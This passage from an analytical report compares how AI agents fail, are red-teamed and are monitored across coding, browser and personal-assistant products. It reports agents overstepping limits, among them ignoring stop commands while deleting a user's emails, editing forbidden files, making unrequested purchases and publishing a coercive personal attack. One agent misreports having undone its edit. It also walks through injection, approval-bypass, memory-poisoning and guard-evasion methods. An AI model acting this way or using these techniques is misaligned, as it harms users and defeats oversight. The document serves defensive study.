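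Even the purpose of the post is uncertain. Wang and colleagues call it retaliation, while Anthropic (2026) describes it as an attempt to coerce the volunteer into reversing the decision. A labeler could avoid choosing between these accounts by recording only the action, which was publishing a personal attack without permission.

### One failure in a repository, a mailbox and a browser

An agent that does more than its user wants can cause trouble in any runtime, but how to classify and fix the problem depends on the details.

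In the repository case, a developer asked Claude Code to change a live web service by adding new code without modifying anything existing. The agent edited a configuration file anyway, and the system would not start. When the developer objected, the agent claimed to have undone the edit, but the change was still there. It also added a library without checking that the hosting platform supported it. The service crashed, and the developer had to roll back to an earlier version.

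In the mailbox case, an alignment director at Meta watched OpenClaw start deleting her Gmail messages in bulk. She repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, but it kept going until she reached her computer and ended the process there. By then, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. Whatever her original request, every deletion after the first stop command went against her instructions.

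In the browser case, a journalist asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites, to find cheap eggs nearby. It bought a dozen through the delivery service Instacart and charged about $31 to his card.

| | Repository (Claude Code) | Mailbox (OpenClaw) | Browser (Operator) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's limit | Explicit: add code only | Explicit: stop | Implied: find, don't buy |
| What the agent did | Edited an existing file | Continued deleting emails | Placed an order |
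| Closest type in the GitHub taxonomy | Constraint violation | Constraint violation; destructive operation | Constraint violation, if an implied limit counts |
| What ended or repaired it | Rolling back the software | Ending the process on the computer; the emails were lost | No chance to stop the order before it went through |

ATBench's category for action scope overreach could cover all three cases, so a broad category can describe the failure in each runtime. The GitHub taxonomy covers the first two, but the third is less clear because the journalist never told Operator not to buy anything. Labelers could disagree about whether a request to find something is also an instruction not to buy it. A note with a browser example would probably settle this more easily than a new category.

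The remedies differ much more than the labels. Developers usually keep earlier versions of their code, so an agent's edits can often be reversed, though any outage they cause cannot. An inbox may have no such history, so limiting bulk deletion in advance is more important. For purchases, a confirmation step like the one in Atlas should be enough if it works reliably.

OpenClaw's users control it through chat, so a command to stop can reach the model as a message it has to interpret, like any other. Wang and colleagues make the same point about rules typed into a prompt, which an agent can weigh against its other instructions. A stop button that acts on the runtime would not depend on the model's judgment. A coding agent would benefit from one too, but its user is more likely to be at the computer where it runs.

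### Why the counts cannot be compared

The GitHub study has 547 failures, while Wang and colleagues' paper describes only two OpenClaw incidents in any detail and one involving Operator. This difference says almost nothing about which product is safest. The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = runs × failures per run × share of failures reported

Suppose a coding agent completes 10 million runs and deletes something important once in every 100,000, or 100 times in total. If users report half of these deletions, there are 50 reports. A browser agent completes only 100,000 runs but makes a serious mistake once in every 1,000, which is also 100 times in total. If users report one in 20 of these mistakes, there are five reports. The coding agent has ten times as many reports, although the browser agent fails 100 times as often per run.

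None of these collections gives the number of runs, and the share of failures that get reported is probably harder to find. Developers have a public place to report bugs, know how to describe them, and often have logs to attach. Someone whose assistant deletes a few emails is less likely to file a report, and may not notice they are gone. News coverage favors dramatic cases and unusual victims. The owner of the deleted inbox worked on AI alignment at Meta, which probably helped the story spread.

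Reporting and screening also affect which failures are counted. Al Hasan and Biswas designed their screening to avoid false alarms, at the risk of missing poorly documented failures. People are also more likely to report severe failures than minor ones. The 60% rated high or critical therefore covers only reported failures that passed the screening, and the share among all failures is probably lower. Problems that companies handle privately don't appear in public trackers.

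Company disclosures have a different bias, because the company decides what to publish. OpenAI did not initially disclose that its agents had been writing to outside websites. Independent researchers found about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI then promised the reporting framework. A company might also stay quiet because it worries that people will see a report as hype. OpenAI kept a report about a misaligned internal model off its official account for this reason, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*.

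A company can look worse because it publishes more about its incidents. Of METR's 44 incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about its models, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. This difference could reflect how much each company published rather than how its agents behaved. METR also chose 18 cases from more than 100 successful attempts at cheating in its own tests because they seemed interesting. It warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

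Better monitoring also raises incident counts. The four incidents that OpenAI added to its list in October all happened in June, but it learned of three of them only in August or September. It has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, so its list could grow faster without its agents becoming less safe.

More detailed records would make some comparisons possible. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what incident reports should contain and what developers should keep for investigators, especially records of the tools an agent used and its written reasoning. Wang and colleagues note that neither public database records how autonomous the agent was, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether it had an approval step, whether anyone could undo the result, or who suffered the harm. In the deleted inbox case, these details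 would show whether OpenClaw had to ask before deleting anything and how many emails it deleted after the first command to stop. Investigators could then compare the incident with one in which a coding agent ignored the same command, even without knowing how often either agent fails.

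## Do red-team findings on one kind of agent hold for another?

Red teams choose what they attack, so they can try similar attacks on several kinds of agent and compare the results, which incident reports do not allow. Their results suggest that the main attack categories, especially indirect prompt injection, apply to coding agents, browser agents and personal assistants. But a success rate measured on one kind of agent does not hold for another. Even the ranking of agents varies between studies, with coding agents the hardest to attack in some and the easiest in others.

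### What Microsoft changed after a year of red teaming

Microsoft revised its taxonomy in June 2026, after 12 months of attacking agents already in use. OpenClaw was one of four reasons for the revision. A security audit soon after OpenClaw's January launch found 512 vulnerabilities, one of which let an attacker run code remotely after a single click. Within a week, more than 1,800 exposed installations were leaking access keys and other credentials, and the skills marketplace contained 336 malicious plugins.

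MCP was another reason, because it had become the de facto standard. In 2025, 99 vulnerabilities in MCP-related software entered the public record. Computer-use agents had also moved from research into products, and the first version had no category designed for them. The last reason was the red-team evidence.

The revision adds seven failure modes. Some describe a new way an attack can work, some split an older category, and two apply only to one protocol or interface.

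| Added failure mode | What goes wrong | Type of addition |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A third-party component contains plain-language instructions that change the agent's behavior | New mechanism |
| Session context contamination | Data planted early in a session skews later steps, though no single step looks wrong | New mechanism |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's goal | Split from agent compromise |
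| Inter-agent trust escalation | An agent claims a false identity or extra permissions, and the coordinating agent does not check | Split, mainly from agent impersonation |
| Computer-use agent visual attack | Something on the screen looks harmless to a person but contains instructions for the agent | One interface |
| MCP or plugin abuse | A server or tool description exploits the trust built into the protocol | One family of protocols |
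| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, memory or approval rules, which helps an attacker plan | An old leak with new consequences |

The last entry fits none of the three types well. Chatbots have long revealed their hidden instructions, and Microsoft says such leaks mostly hurt a company's reputation. When an agent reveals its instructions, an attacker also learns which tools are worth targeting.

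Several of the new categories overlap. A poisoned tool description on a third-party MCP server fits both supply chain compromise and MCP abuse. It also fits goal hijacking if it redirects the agent. The MCP category may need a new name, as MITRE's plugin category did, if products move to another protocol.

### Which predictions held

Microsoft's testers bypassed human approval more consistently than they exploited any other failure. They wore people down with repeated requests, took advantage of agents that did not always ask for approval, and split harmful actions into steps too small to need review. Indirect prompt injection was their most reliable way in, and they often combined it with memory poisoning. The 2025 version had listed approval bypass, indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning as failures already known from other AI systems.

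Microsoft reports no comparable findings for most of the multi-agent failures it had presented as unique to agents, although it added inter-agent trust escalation to its taxonomy. It says the evidence confirmed some predictions and falsified others, but in its announcement it does not identify them or mention removing any category.

The announcement also gives no counts by product, so it doesn't show whether approval bypass is more common in coding agents or browser agents. OpenClaw runs host commands without requiring approval by default, so finding no approval bypass there would not be evidence that it is safe.

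Microsoft recommends that red teamers ask whether each category can occur in the system they are testing. That is a better starting point than making all seven additions mandatory, which the same announcement also advises. The mandatory list needs some adjustment for each product, since a visual attack cannot work on an agent that reads only text.

### A stable category can have an unstable success rate

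A category is stable if its label describes the same failure in a new product, but attacks in that category may still succeed much more or less often there. For example, indirect prompt injection could mean the same thing for two agents but succeed ten times as often against one as against the other.

Success rates also have more than one definition. In a public competition in March and April 2025, Gray Swan (2025), a company that runs such contests, counted 62,000 successful attacks in 1.8 million attempts, about 3.4%. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on that competition, reports success rates near 100%. The two figures are compatible if the higher one measures whether repeated attacks eventually work.

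If every attempt has the same independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A company that reports success per attempt can therefore seem far safer than one that reports success per attacker, even if their agents are equally vulnerable.

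### Three settings in one competition

The late-2025 contest that OpenClaw's documentation cites compared three kinds of agent under the same rules. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how 464 participants made 272,000 attacks on 13 models. In each scenario, the participant controlled part of one outside source, such as an email, a code file or a region of a web page. The participant saw the conversation so far and knew which harmful action to aim for. The agent then had one turn to respond.

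The harmful action was always close to the agent's real task. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. A successful attack made the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

| Setting | Scenarios | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use, such as shopping, health care and home automation | 18 | 4.82% |
| Computer use | 8 | 3.13% |
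| Coding | 15 | 2.51% |

With so many attempts, chance alone cannot explain these gaps, but the settings differed in other ways. Dziemian and colleagues built the coding scenarios from real coding sessions, while a language model simulated some of the tool results in the tool-use scenarios. They suspect that the coding scenarios looked more like the material used in safety training. Three of the models could not process images, so the computer-use figure comes from fewer models.

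The ranking of the settings varied by model. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time in computer use and 8.9% in tool use. Claude Opus 4.5 was much more robust, but it was also weaker in computer use, where attacks succeeded 1.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% in tool use. A company that set its test priorities from the overall averages would have picked the wrong setting for both models.

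The most effective strategies also differed between settings. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attacks into 27 strategies and ranked them within each setting. Only one strategy, hiding a harmful command among harmless ones, made the top three in more than one setting. A red team therefore cannot assume that its best methods against coding agents will work on a browser agent.

One group of 63 nearly identical attacks, which presented the task as a simulation with its own control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. No setting had more than 18 scenarios, so these attacks must have worked in at least two settings. However, participants changed a few words to suit each scenario, and the study did not systematically test attacks from one setting in another.

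### The same attacks in different runtimes

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) came closer to a controlled comparison of runtimes in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*. They simulated more than 50 services, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack, and wrote harmful goals for 14 domains. An automated attacker had up to ten rounds to reach each goal against a stand-in agent, such as GPT-5.1 running in OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents. The researchers kept the attacks that worked and replayed them on other agents. A program then checked the outcome directly, for example by looking for an unauthorized payment.

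GPT-5.2 ran in both the Agents SDK and OpenClaw, so its results on indirect attacks show what changes between the two when the model and the attacks stay the same.

| Domain | GPT-5.2 in Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow (email, calendar and similar tools) | 63.1% | 26.1% |
| Files on the computer | 44.3% | 20.0% |
| Finance | 40.4% | 26.2% |
| Coding | 79.3% | 65.3% |
| Legal | 66.2% | 65.0% |
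| Medical | 47.2% | 48.2% |
| Browser | 24.8% | 27.6% |
| Average of all 14 domains | 46.7% | 35.6% |

Chen and colleagues credit OpenClaw's design for the lower average. They may be right, but they tuned the attacks against an agent built with OpenAI's Agents SDK, so some of the drop could be because the attacks suited OpenClaw less well. Tuning attacks against OpenClaw and replaying them on the Agents SDK would help settle this. The drop also varied by domain, with the attack success rate falling by more than half for office tasks and barely changing in the legal and medical domains.

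The attack's entry point also mattered. Attacks on Gemini 3 Pro in Google's agent toolkit succeeded 83.3% of the time through skills, 63.4% through tool descriptions, and 26.7% through ordinary content such as an email. This is probably because agents are supposed to follow skills and tool descriptions but have some training in distrusting email. For Claude Code, the three rates were much closer together, between 19.7% and 31.4%.

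Chen and colleagues also argue that OpenClaw has stronger safeguards against malicious tools, since these attacks succeeded only 21.1% of the time with GPT-5.5. But the rate was 63.8% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about as high as for Google's toolkit with Gemini, so a result for OpenClaw means little without knowing which model was used.

One failure does seem to come from the runtime. Agents in OpenAI's and Google's toolkits often carried out a harmful action and then refused the request, so a tester who read only the final reply would record a successful refusal. Chen and colleagues suspect that these toolkits encourage a model to call several tools at once, whereas Claude Code and OpenClaw call them one at a time.

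### Are coding agents safer than browser agents?

*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) reached the opposite ranking from the public competition. Saban attacked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as they completed tasks on imitation websites, including a bank, a shop and an email service. None of the 140 attacks on multi-step tasks succeeded, excluding a banking task whose correct answer changed during the experiment, though the true success rate could be as high as 2.6%.

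The same two models did much worse in a coding runtime, where Saban hid the attacks in skill files. Averaged across the methods tested, 33.3% of attacks succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 and 66.8% against GPT-5.4. One method worked on Sonnet in all 40 attempts.

Saban concludes that developers have trained their models to resist attacks in browsers in particular. Sonnet 4.6's results support this, since it resisted the browser attacks even when its instructions told it to follow any notices on the page. But the browser attacks came through web pages, which are untrusted content, while the coding attacks came through skills, which an agent loads in order to follow. Chen and colleagues found a large gap between skills and ordinary content with the model and runtime held fixed, so this difference may explain part of the gap Saban found between browser and coding agents. A fairer test would also give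 the browser agent a malicious skill and put hostile text in the coding agent's source files.

The table shows these results alongside others that cover both settings. The Claude Opus 4.6 figures come from Anthropic's own tests in February 2026, as reported by VentureBeat.

| Source | Model and runtime | Coding | Browser or computer use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | 13 models together | 2.51% | 3.13% |
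| VentureBeat | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% in 200 attempts | 17.8% on one attempt; 78.6% by the 200th |
| Saban | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 0% |
| Saban | GPT-5.4 | 66.8% | 0% |
| Chen and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code | 56.0% | 4.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw | 7.9% | 17.5% |

Coding agents are safer in three rows and more vulnerable in the other three. Rates in different rows are not comparable because the attackers had different powers and numbers of attempts. Comparisons within a row are fairer, and their mixed results suggest that neither product is safer in general.

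The Opus 4.6 result also shows that the success rate for one attempt is a poor predictor of the rate over many. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, 200 attempts would almost always include at least one success. The actual figure was 78.6%, so attacks probably failed nearly every time in some test scenarios and succeeded quickly in others.

Older browser studies are hard to use as a check. Saban reviewed six papers that reported high attack success rates. In four, the main target model was no longer available and the researchers had not published the exact text of their best attacks, so Saban had to write approximations by hand. Saban also tried an automated attacker with five attempts per case. It failed in all 100 attempts, but a better-funded attacker might have done better.

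### Attacks and defenses on other models

A success rate also depends on which model the attacker was targeting. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model in the competition. The attacks worked 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, and 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5.

How well an attack transferred depended heavily on which model it had first worked on. The 44 attacks that originally succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A team that wants attacks it can reuse on several products would therefore do best to look for them on the model that is hardest to attack.

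Some attacks failed when repeated on a model they had already worked on, so some failures to transfer are due to chance. Studies of transfer therefore need a baseline that measures how often attacks work again on the same model. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou, one of Gray Swan's competition organizers, says 15% to 50% of attacks also work on other models, but readers cannot interpret that range without the baseline.

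OpenAI has tested whether defenses carry over between settings. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to attack other models while those models learned to resist it, in environments that included web browsing, email, coding and screenshots. When the researchers trained an early version of the attacker against nine models, its attacks on one often failed on the others because it had learned each model's particular weaknesses.

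They then used the attacker to train GPT-5.6, but left out all coding tasks and one set of tasks from each of the other areas. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each test it hadn't trained on, and 89% in the best case. Some of the resistance it learned from web pages and email therefore seems to help with code. That still leaves many failures for a product that reads thousands of files.

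Attack success rates also change quickly with new models. GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack from the public competition's benchmark. According to Saban, the attack success rate in Anthropic's browser test was 49.36% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.29% for Sonnet 4.6. In July 2026, Anthropic reported further large gains for Claude Opus 5 across coding, computer use and browser use. The rates could fall without any change to the categories in these tests.

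A low attack success rate doesn't guarantee that an agent is safe either. In a public challenge in June 2026, 6,000 attempts to trick one AI assistant failed. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, still advised against using such a system where an attack could cause irreversible damage. A more sophisticated attacker might have succeeded.

### What browser and computer-use agents add

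Visual deception is the clearest gap in a list written for coding agents. Microsoft's examples include text too small for a person to read, buttons placed outside the visible part of the screen, and images that contain instructions. The attacker in Wallace and colleagues' work also produced images, including a realistic coffee receipt with a hostile web address printed on it.

The basic failure is still indirect prompt injection, since the agent follows instructions from an untrusted source, but the instructions arrive in a new way. This matters for defenses because a filter that scans a page's text will not detect words inside a picture. A taxonomy could record the entry point in a separate field instead of creating a new failure mode for each medium.

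The category of visual attacks also applies beyond browsers, to any agent that reads images. In one of Chen and colleagues' cases, an agent that controlled a Windows computer read an image containing hidden text and sent saved Wi-Fi passwords to an attacker. A coding agent that accepts screenshots of bugs could face the same risk.

Some visual tricks work better than others. Saban repeated part of an earlier test on recent models. One of 30 fake pop-ups led an agent to attempt the harmful action, compared with 5 of 20 malicious passages in the page's own content. The samples are small, and in most of the five cases the agent went to the attacker's page but could get no further because the test site required a login.

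An agent working in a person's own browser might already be logged in to that person's accounts. Coding agents also hold passwords and keys, but those usually open particular services. A logged-in browser can give an agent access to a bank, an inbox and a work account in one session, and the sites may be unable to distinguish the agent from its user. A test on imitation websites with no active accounts can correctly identify a failure and still badly underestimate the harm it would cause.

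### What personal assistants add

Research on OpenClaw-style assistants focuses especially on what remains after a conversation ends. According to *ZoneClaw* (2026), the assistant can edit the memory and instruction files it loads into future sessions. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) builds its own taxonomy around this lasting state, which includes memory, identity settings and skills.

Red teams often assume that an attacker cannot change a privileged file such as AGENTS.md, which holds a user's standing instructions. Wallace and colleagues, for example, do not let their attacker change such files. This makes sense if only the user can edit the file, but OpenClaw's agent can edit its own copy, so a hostile message might get it to rewrite the instructions for every later session. The public competition could not detect such an attack because each scenario ended after one turn.

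False information can also enter an agent's memory through background work. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) describes a file of tasks for OpenClaw to perform in the background. As the title suggests, these tasks can let false information into memory without the owner noticing. Testers using a risk list for coding agents that includes memory poisoning might still look for it only in sessions that a developer started.

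Skills can spread with little human involvement. According to *VeriGrey* (2026), the second most downloaded skill on OpenClaw's marketplace lets the assistant find and add other skills by itself. Existing scanners check skills one at a time, so they do not assess what the agent does with them.

OpenClaw differs from Claude Code and Codex mostly in degree. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) identifies three defining features of assistants like OpenClaw: tools and skills, persistent memory, and access to the operating system. Claude Code and Codex have versions of all three. OpenClaw's messaging channels are a bigger difference. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes a central program that connects OpenClaw to all of these channels, and each channel can bring in people with different rights to give the agent instructions.

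Wallace and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a different agent, which ran a vending machine business in OpenAI's office and took requests over Slack. Their attacker practiced on a simulation, then sent the real agent a message that falsely appeared to come from a trusted administrator. In response, the agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new product worth more than $100 to sell, also for 50 cents, and canceled another customer's order.

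Microsoft's new category of inter-agent trust escalation covers agents that lie about their identity, but not people who do. OWASP's identity spoofing and the sender ambiguity category that Yang and colleagues added for OpenClaw match that case more closely. Both also apply to agents that aren't personal assistants, such as the vending machine agent.

Assistants also connect apps that an attacker can use together. In one of Chen and colleagues' cases, one planted request changed the user's emergency contact, and another asked the agent to send a deposit to that contact. Each request looked harmless on its own. A red team that tested email and payments separately could have missed the theft.

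### Seven risk domains, two agents

*Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, September 2026) tested two very different agents with the same seven-domain taxonomy, which draws on OWASP's work. One agent was a restaurant receptionist that took and canceled bookings, and the other was a stock adviser made up of three cooperating agents. Each ran on four models and faced 120 automatically generated scenarios per domain, mostly conversations with a hostile user.

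A judge model scored every conversation from 0 to 100 by how much of a checklist the agent violated, and the researchers reviewed the most serious findings. The scores are therefore not attack success rates. The table gives the average score over the four models.

| Domain | Restaurant receptionist | Stock adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (pursuing the wrong goal) | 56.25 | 56.25 |
| Output quality | 26.25 | 42.50 |
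| Tool misuse | 15.00 | 28.75 |
| Privacy | 37.50 | 65.00 |
| Reliability and observability | 21.25 | 33.75 |
| Agent behavior (manipulation or deception) | 31.25 | 46.25 |
| Access control | 18.75 | 11.25 |
| Overall | 29.49 | 40.53 |

Both agents score highest in governance, privacy and agent behavior. Kumar, Birur and colleagues take this as evidence that an agent's design matters more than its model. The comparison cannot establish that, because the two agents differ in task, tools, data, framework and the number of agents involved. The model also made a large difference in places. With GPT-4.1 nano, the stock adviser scored 85 for agent behavior, far above its average of 46.25.

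The stock adviser's low score for access control is partly an error, because one model crashed during that test and received a zero. Without that zero, the average rises from 11.25 to 15. The researchers also replaced scenarios that provoked no concerning response from a baseline agent, which probably raised all the scores.

The low scores for tool misuse do not contradict the high success rates for indirect injection elsewhere. Although the taxonomy places prompt injection under tool misuse, these attacks came through the conversation with the user, not through instructions planted in content such as a restaurant review or market report.

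The governance scores are the hardest to interpret because both agents scored 56.25 but failed in different ways. The receptionist often canceled or overwrote bookings to clear a queue. The stock adviser's problem was more often confusion about roles or an attacker redefining the goal. A restaurant could address the receptionist's problem by requiring approval for cancellations, but that would not help the stock adviser.

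## Do detectors built for one product's risks work on another's?

Red teaming finds attacks before release, and a guard model can catch the runs that go wrong afterward. A guard trained on labeled examples learns what the taxonomy behind the labels counts as dangerous, so using it on a new product is a practical test of whether the taxonomy transfers. Guards trained on agent trajectories usually do better on a new product than guards trained on chat. But the same guard can get very different scores on two tests of one product, and some guards raise many more false alarms when the same action is written as a shell command. A low score on a new product is therefore weak evidence that the product's risks are different.

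### How the test works

In the ATBench benchmarks, a guard receives the trajectory and descriptions of the available tools. A single unsafe step makes the whole run unsafe. A run counts as safe if the agent is attacked but refuses and takes no unsafe step. Recall is the share of unsafe runs that the guard catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe runs that it flags.

Researchers can also calculate recall for one category at a time. For example, they can count how many of the runs labeled "repository artifact injection" the guard flagged. The guard doesn't have to name the category, which would be much harder.

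### The same detectors on OpenClaw and Codex

Yang and colleagues ran 11 models on their OpenClaw and Codex benchmarks, and the table shows seven of them. Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard are guards built mainly for chat, AgentDoG is one for agent trajectories, and the other three are general-purpose models. The false-alarm rates were calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

| Model | Recall, OpenClaw | Recall, Codex | False alarms, OpenClaw | False alarms, Codex |
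|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | 17.6% | 2.0% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 40.2% | 10.4% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama-Guard-4-12B | 60.0% | 34.0% | 5% | 5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 39.2% | 13% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 87.5% | 78.8% | 22% | 26% |
| AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B | 92.9% | 92.0% | 21% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.5% | 99.2% | 99% | 90% |

Recall is a better measure than accuracy for comparing OpenClaw and Codex because accuracy depends on the share of unsafe runs, which is 59% for OpenClaw and 50% for Codex. Qwen3Guard's accuracy rose slightly, from 50.6% on OpenClaw to 51.0% on Codex, even though it caught almost none of the unsafe Codex runs. This happened because it answered "safe" nearly every time and a larger share of the Codex runs were safe.

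Recall alone can also mislead. Llama-3.1-8B has the highest recall on Codex only because it flags nearly every run. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports that its small model for spotting abnormal agent runs has recall of 0.86 and 0.92 on two outside test sets made up mostly of abnormal runs, but a detector that flagged every run would score 1.00.

Llama-3.3-70B flagged a smaller share of both safe and unsafe runs on Codex, so part of its lower recall comes from flagging less often overall. Llama-Guard-4 had the same false-alarm rate on both products but caught a far smaller share of unsafe runs on Codex, so it was worse at telling safe runs from unsafe ones there. AgentDoG kept its recall but had a higher false-alarm rate on Codex. Its accuracy fell from 87.2% to 82.2%, and about a third of that drop comes from the different mix of safe and unsafe runs.

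None of the seven models was built specifically for OpenClaw, so the drop from OpenClaw to Codex does not measure what a detector loses when it is used on a product it wasn't built for. *AgentDoG 1.5* reports that on the general ATBench benchmark, Llama-Guard-4 caught only 30.9% of unsafe runs, slightly fewer than on Codex. The first version of AgentDoG was 64.0% accurate there, well below its scores on the two new products, because it flagged about 61% of the safe runs. By this comparison, Codex isn't unusually hard, and the OpenClaw set may simply be easy.

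AgentDoG also had an advantage on both products, because closely related programs generated its training data and the test runs. It may have learned to recognize patterns in those programs' output as well as the risks.

### Where the Codex runs are hardest

Yang and colleagues compared three of the stronger models by category. On OpenClaw, the hard cases were mostly attacks that came through the user's prompt, along with some leaks and misleading statements. On Codex, Qwen3.5-397B and especially Llama-3.3-70B had trouble with more categories. They fell furthest behind AgentDoG on these:

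- unreliable or misleading information
- compromised dependencies or MCP servers
- instructions hidden in repository files
- destructive edits to the workspace
- unsafe shell commands or scripts
- misleading or unverified claims by the agent

Four of the six are the categories Yang and colleagues added for Codex. This could mean coding agents bring risks that general models don't detect. But the OpenClaw benchmark has no runs with those four labels, so nobody can compare recall for them across the two products. The other two come from the original taxonomy, so their difficulty can't be due to new kinds of risk. For example, to detect a false claim that a fix works, a guard has to read the test output and identify what is missing.

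The category results are also imprecise because each category has few runs. If a guard catches 8 of 16, its true recall could plausibly be from about 25% to 75%.

### Training on the new log format

AgentDoG 1.5 received extra training on trajectories in the OpenClaw and Codex formats. The 4-billion-parameter version then reached 84.0% accuracy on OpenClaw and 80.0% on Codex. The 0.8-billion-parameter version reached 78.4% and 70.2%.

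These are good scores for small models, but they don't show how much the format training helped, because *AgentDoG 1.5* gives no scores for the same models without it. The nearest comparison is the earlier AgentDoG, which scored 87.2% and 82.2% with no reported format training. The newer model did slightly worse on both products, although it beat the older one by 8.4 points on the general benchmark. The models also differ in base model and training data, and with 500 runs per product, gaps of two or three points could be due to chance. Still, these results don't suggest that a guard needs format training to do well.

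### The same action in a different form

*ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) isolates part of the format problem. A program rewrote each action that an agent was about to perform. A hotel reservation, for instance, might change from a structured request to a line of Python or a shell command. The program then converted each version back to check that the tool and its inputs were unchanged. The user's request, the earlier steps and the correct answer stayed the same, so any change in the guard's verdict came from how the action was written.

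The table shows results for 868 safe actions from AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark. The first five models are guards built for agents.

| Model | False alarms, original form | Change as Python | Change as a shell command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 16% | +5.1 points | +47.1 points |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +18.7 | +29.8 |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +13.4 | +26.8 |
| TS-Guard | 8% | +5.3 | +21.2 |
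| StepGuard | 4% | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 0 | +2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0 | 0 |

Changing only the form of the action increased false alarms more for four of the five agent guards than moving from OpenClaw to Codex did for AgentDoG. StepGuard, the exception, was trained on examples that pair different actions with the same context. This may have helped, but Demirkiran and Ernstberger say five guards are too few to identify the reason.

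All five guards caught at least as many unsafe AgentDojo actions in shell form as in the original form, and four became more likely to flag an action. Llama-Guard-4 and Llama-3.3-70B, by contrast, missed more unsafe runs on Codex. An unfamiliar format could therefore explain AgentDoG's extra false alarms on Codex better than it explains the Llama models' misses. But neither Llama model was in this experiment, and Codex logs differ from OpenClaw logs in more than the form of each action.

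Only some logs include the agent's written reasoning. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the reasoning from logs, AgentDoG's false alarm rate rose by another 11.9 points, while Claude Sonnet 5's fell by 3.2. Two products that took identical actions could therefore get different verdicts if only one records its reasoning.

A program of about 40 lines that turns the shell command back into the original request removes the problem completely. It works because Demirkiran and Ernstberger wrote the commands to be reversible. A real coding agent might write a script with loops and variables, which no such program could reliably convert.

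Other evidence suggests that reading logs is a large part of the task. *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 guards on 12 categories of risk. A guard's score correlated strongly (0.79) with its skill at handling structured data, and hardly at all with its resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. This is only a correlation, but it fits the results for chat guards, which are trained on few tool logs.

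Whether a guard works on another product also depends on how much of a run it has to judge. Claude Code's classifier reviews actions before they happen, while AgentDoG was designed to judge a complete run. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that AgentDoG averaged 74.1% accuracy on whole runs and 52.5% on single steps, while TS-Guard, which was built for single steps, averaged 71.5% on whole runs and 84.0% on single steps. A company could easily mistake this kind of mismatch for a failure of the taxonomy.

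### Separating new risks from new logs

To find out how much each factor matters, researchers could write the same runs in two log formats, one the guard knows and one it doesn't. Half the runs would contain risks from the guard's training and half would contain new ones. Suppose recall came out like this:

| | Familiar log format | New log format |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar risks | 90% | 80% |
| New risks | 70% | 50% |

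In this made-up example, the new format alone lowers the detector's score by 10 points, and the new risks alone lower it by 20. Together they lower it by 40. The extra 10 points come from the combination, so there is no single correct way to divide the total loss between the format and the risks.

The researchers would need to check that the new risks weren't simply harder to spot, perhaps by having specialists judge the same runs. They would also need to report false alarms in all four cells. To see which kind of training helps, they could train one copy of the guard on old risks in the new format and another on new risks in the old format, and test both on new risks in the new format.

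Nobody has yet done this for OpenClaw and Codex, so we don't know how much of the Llama models' missed runs to attribute to the logs and how much to the risks.

### A guard trained on OpenClaw

In *BraveGuard*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing one product's detector on another product. They collected threats from 110 papers, turned them into 7,308 tasks, and trained guards on records of OpenClaw attempting such tasks. They then tested one guard on a 500-run version of ATBench without converting ATBench's logs to the OpenClaw format.

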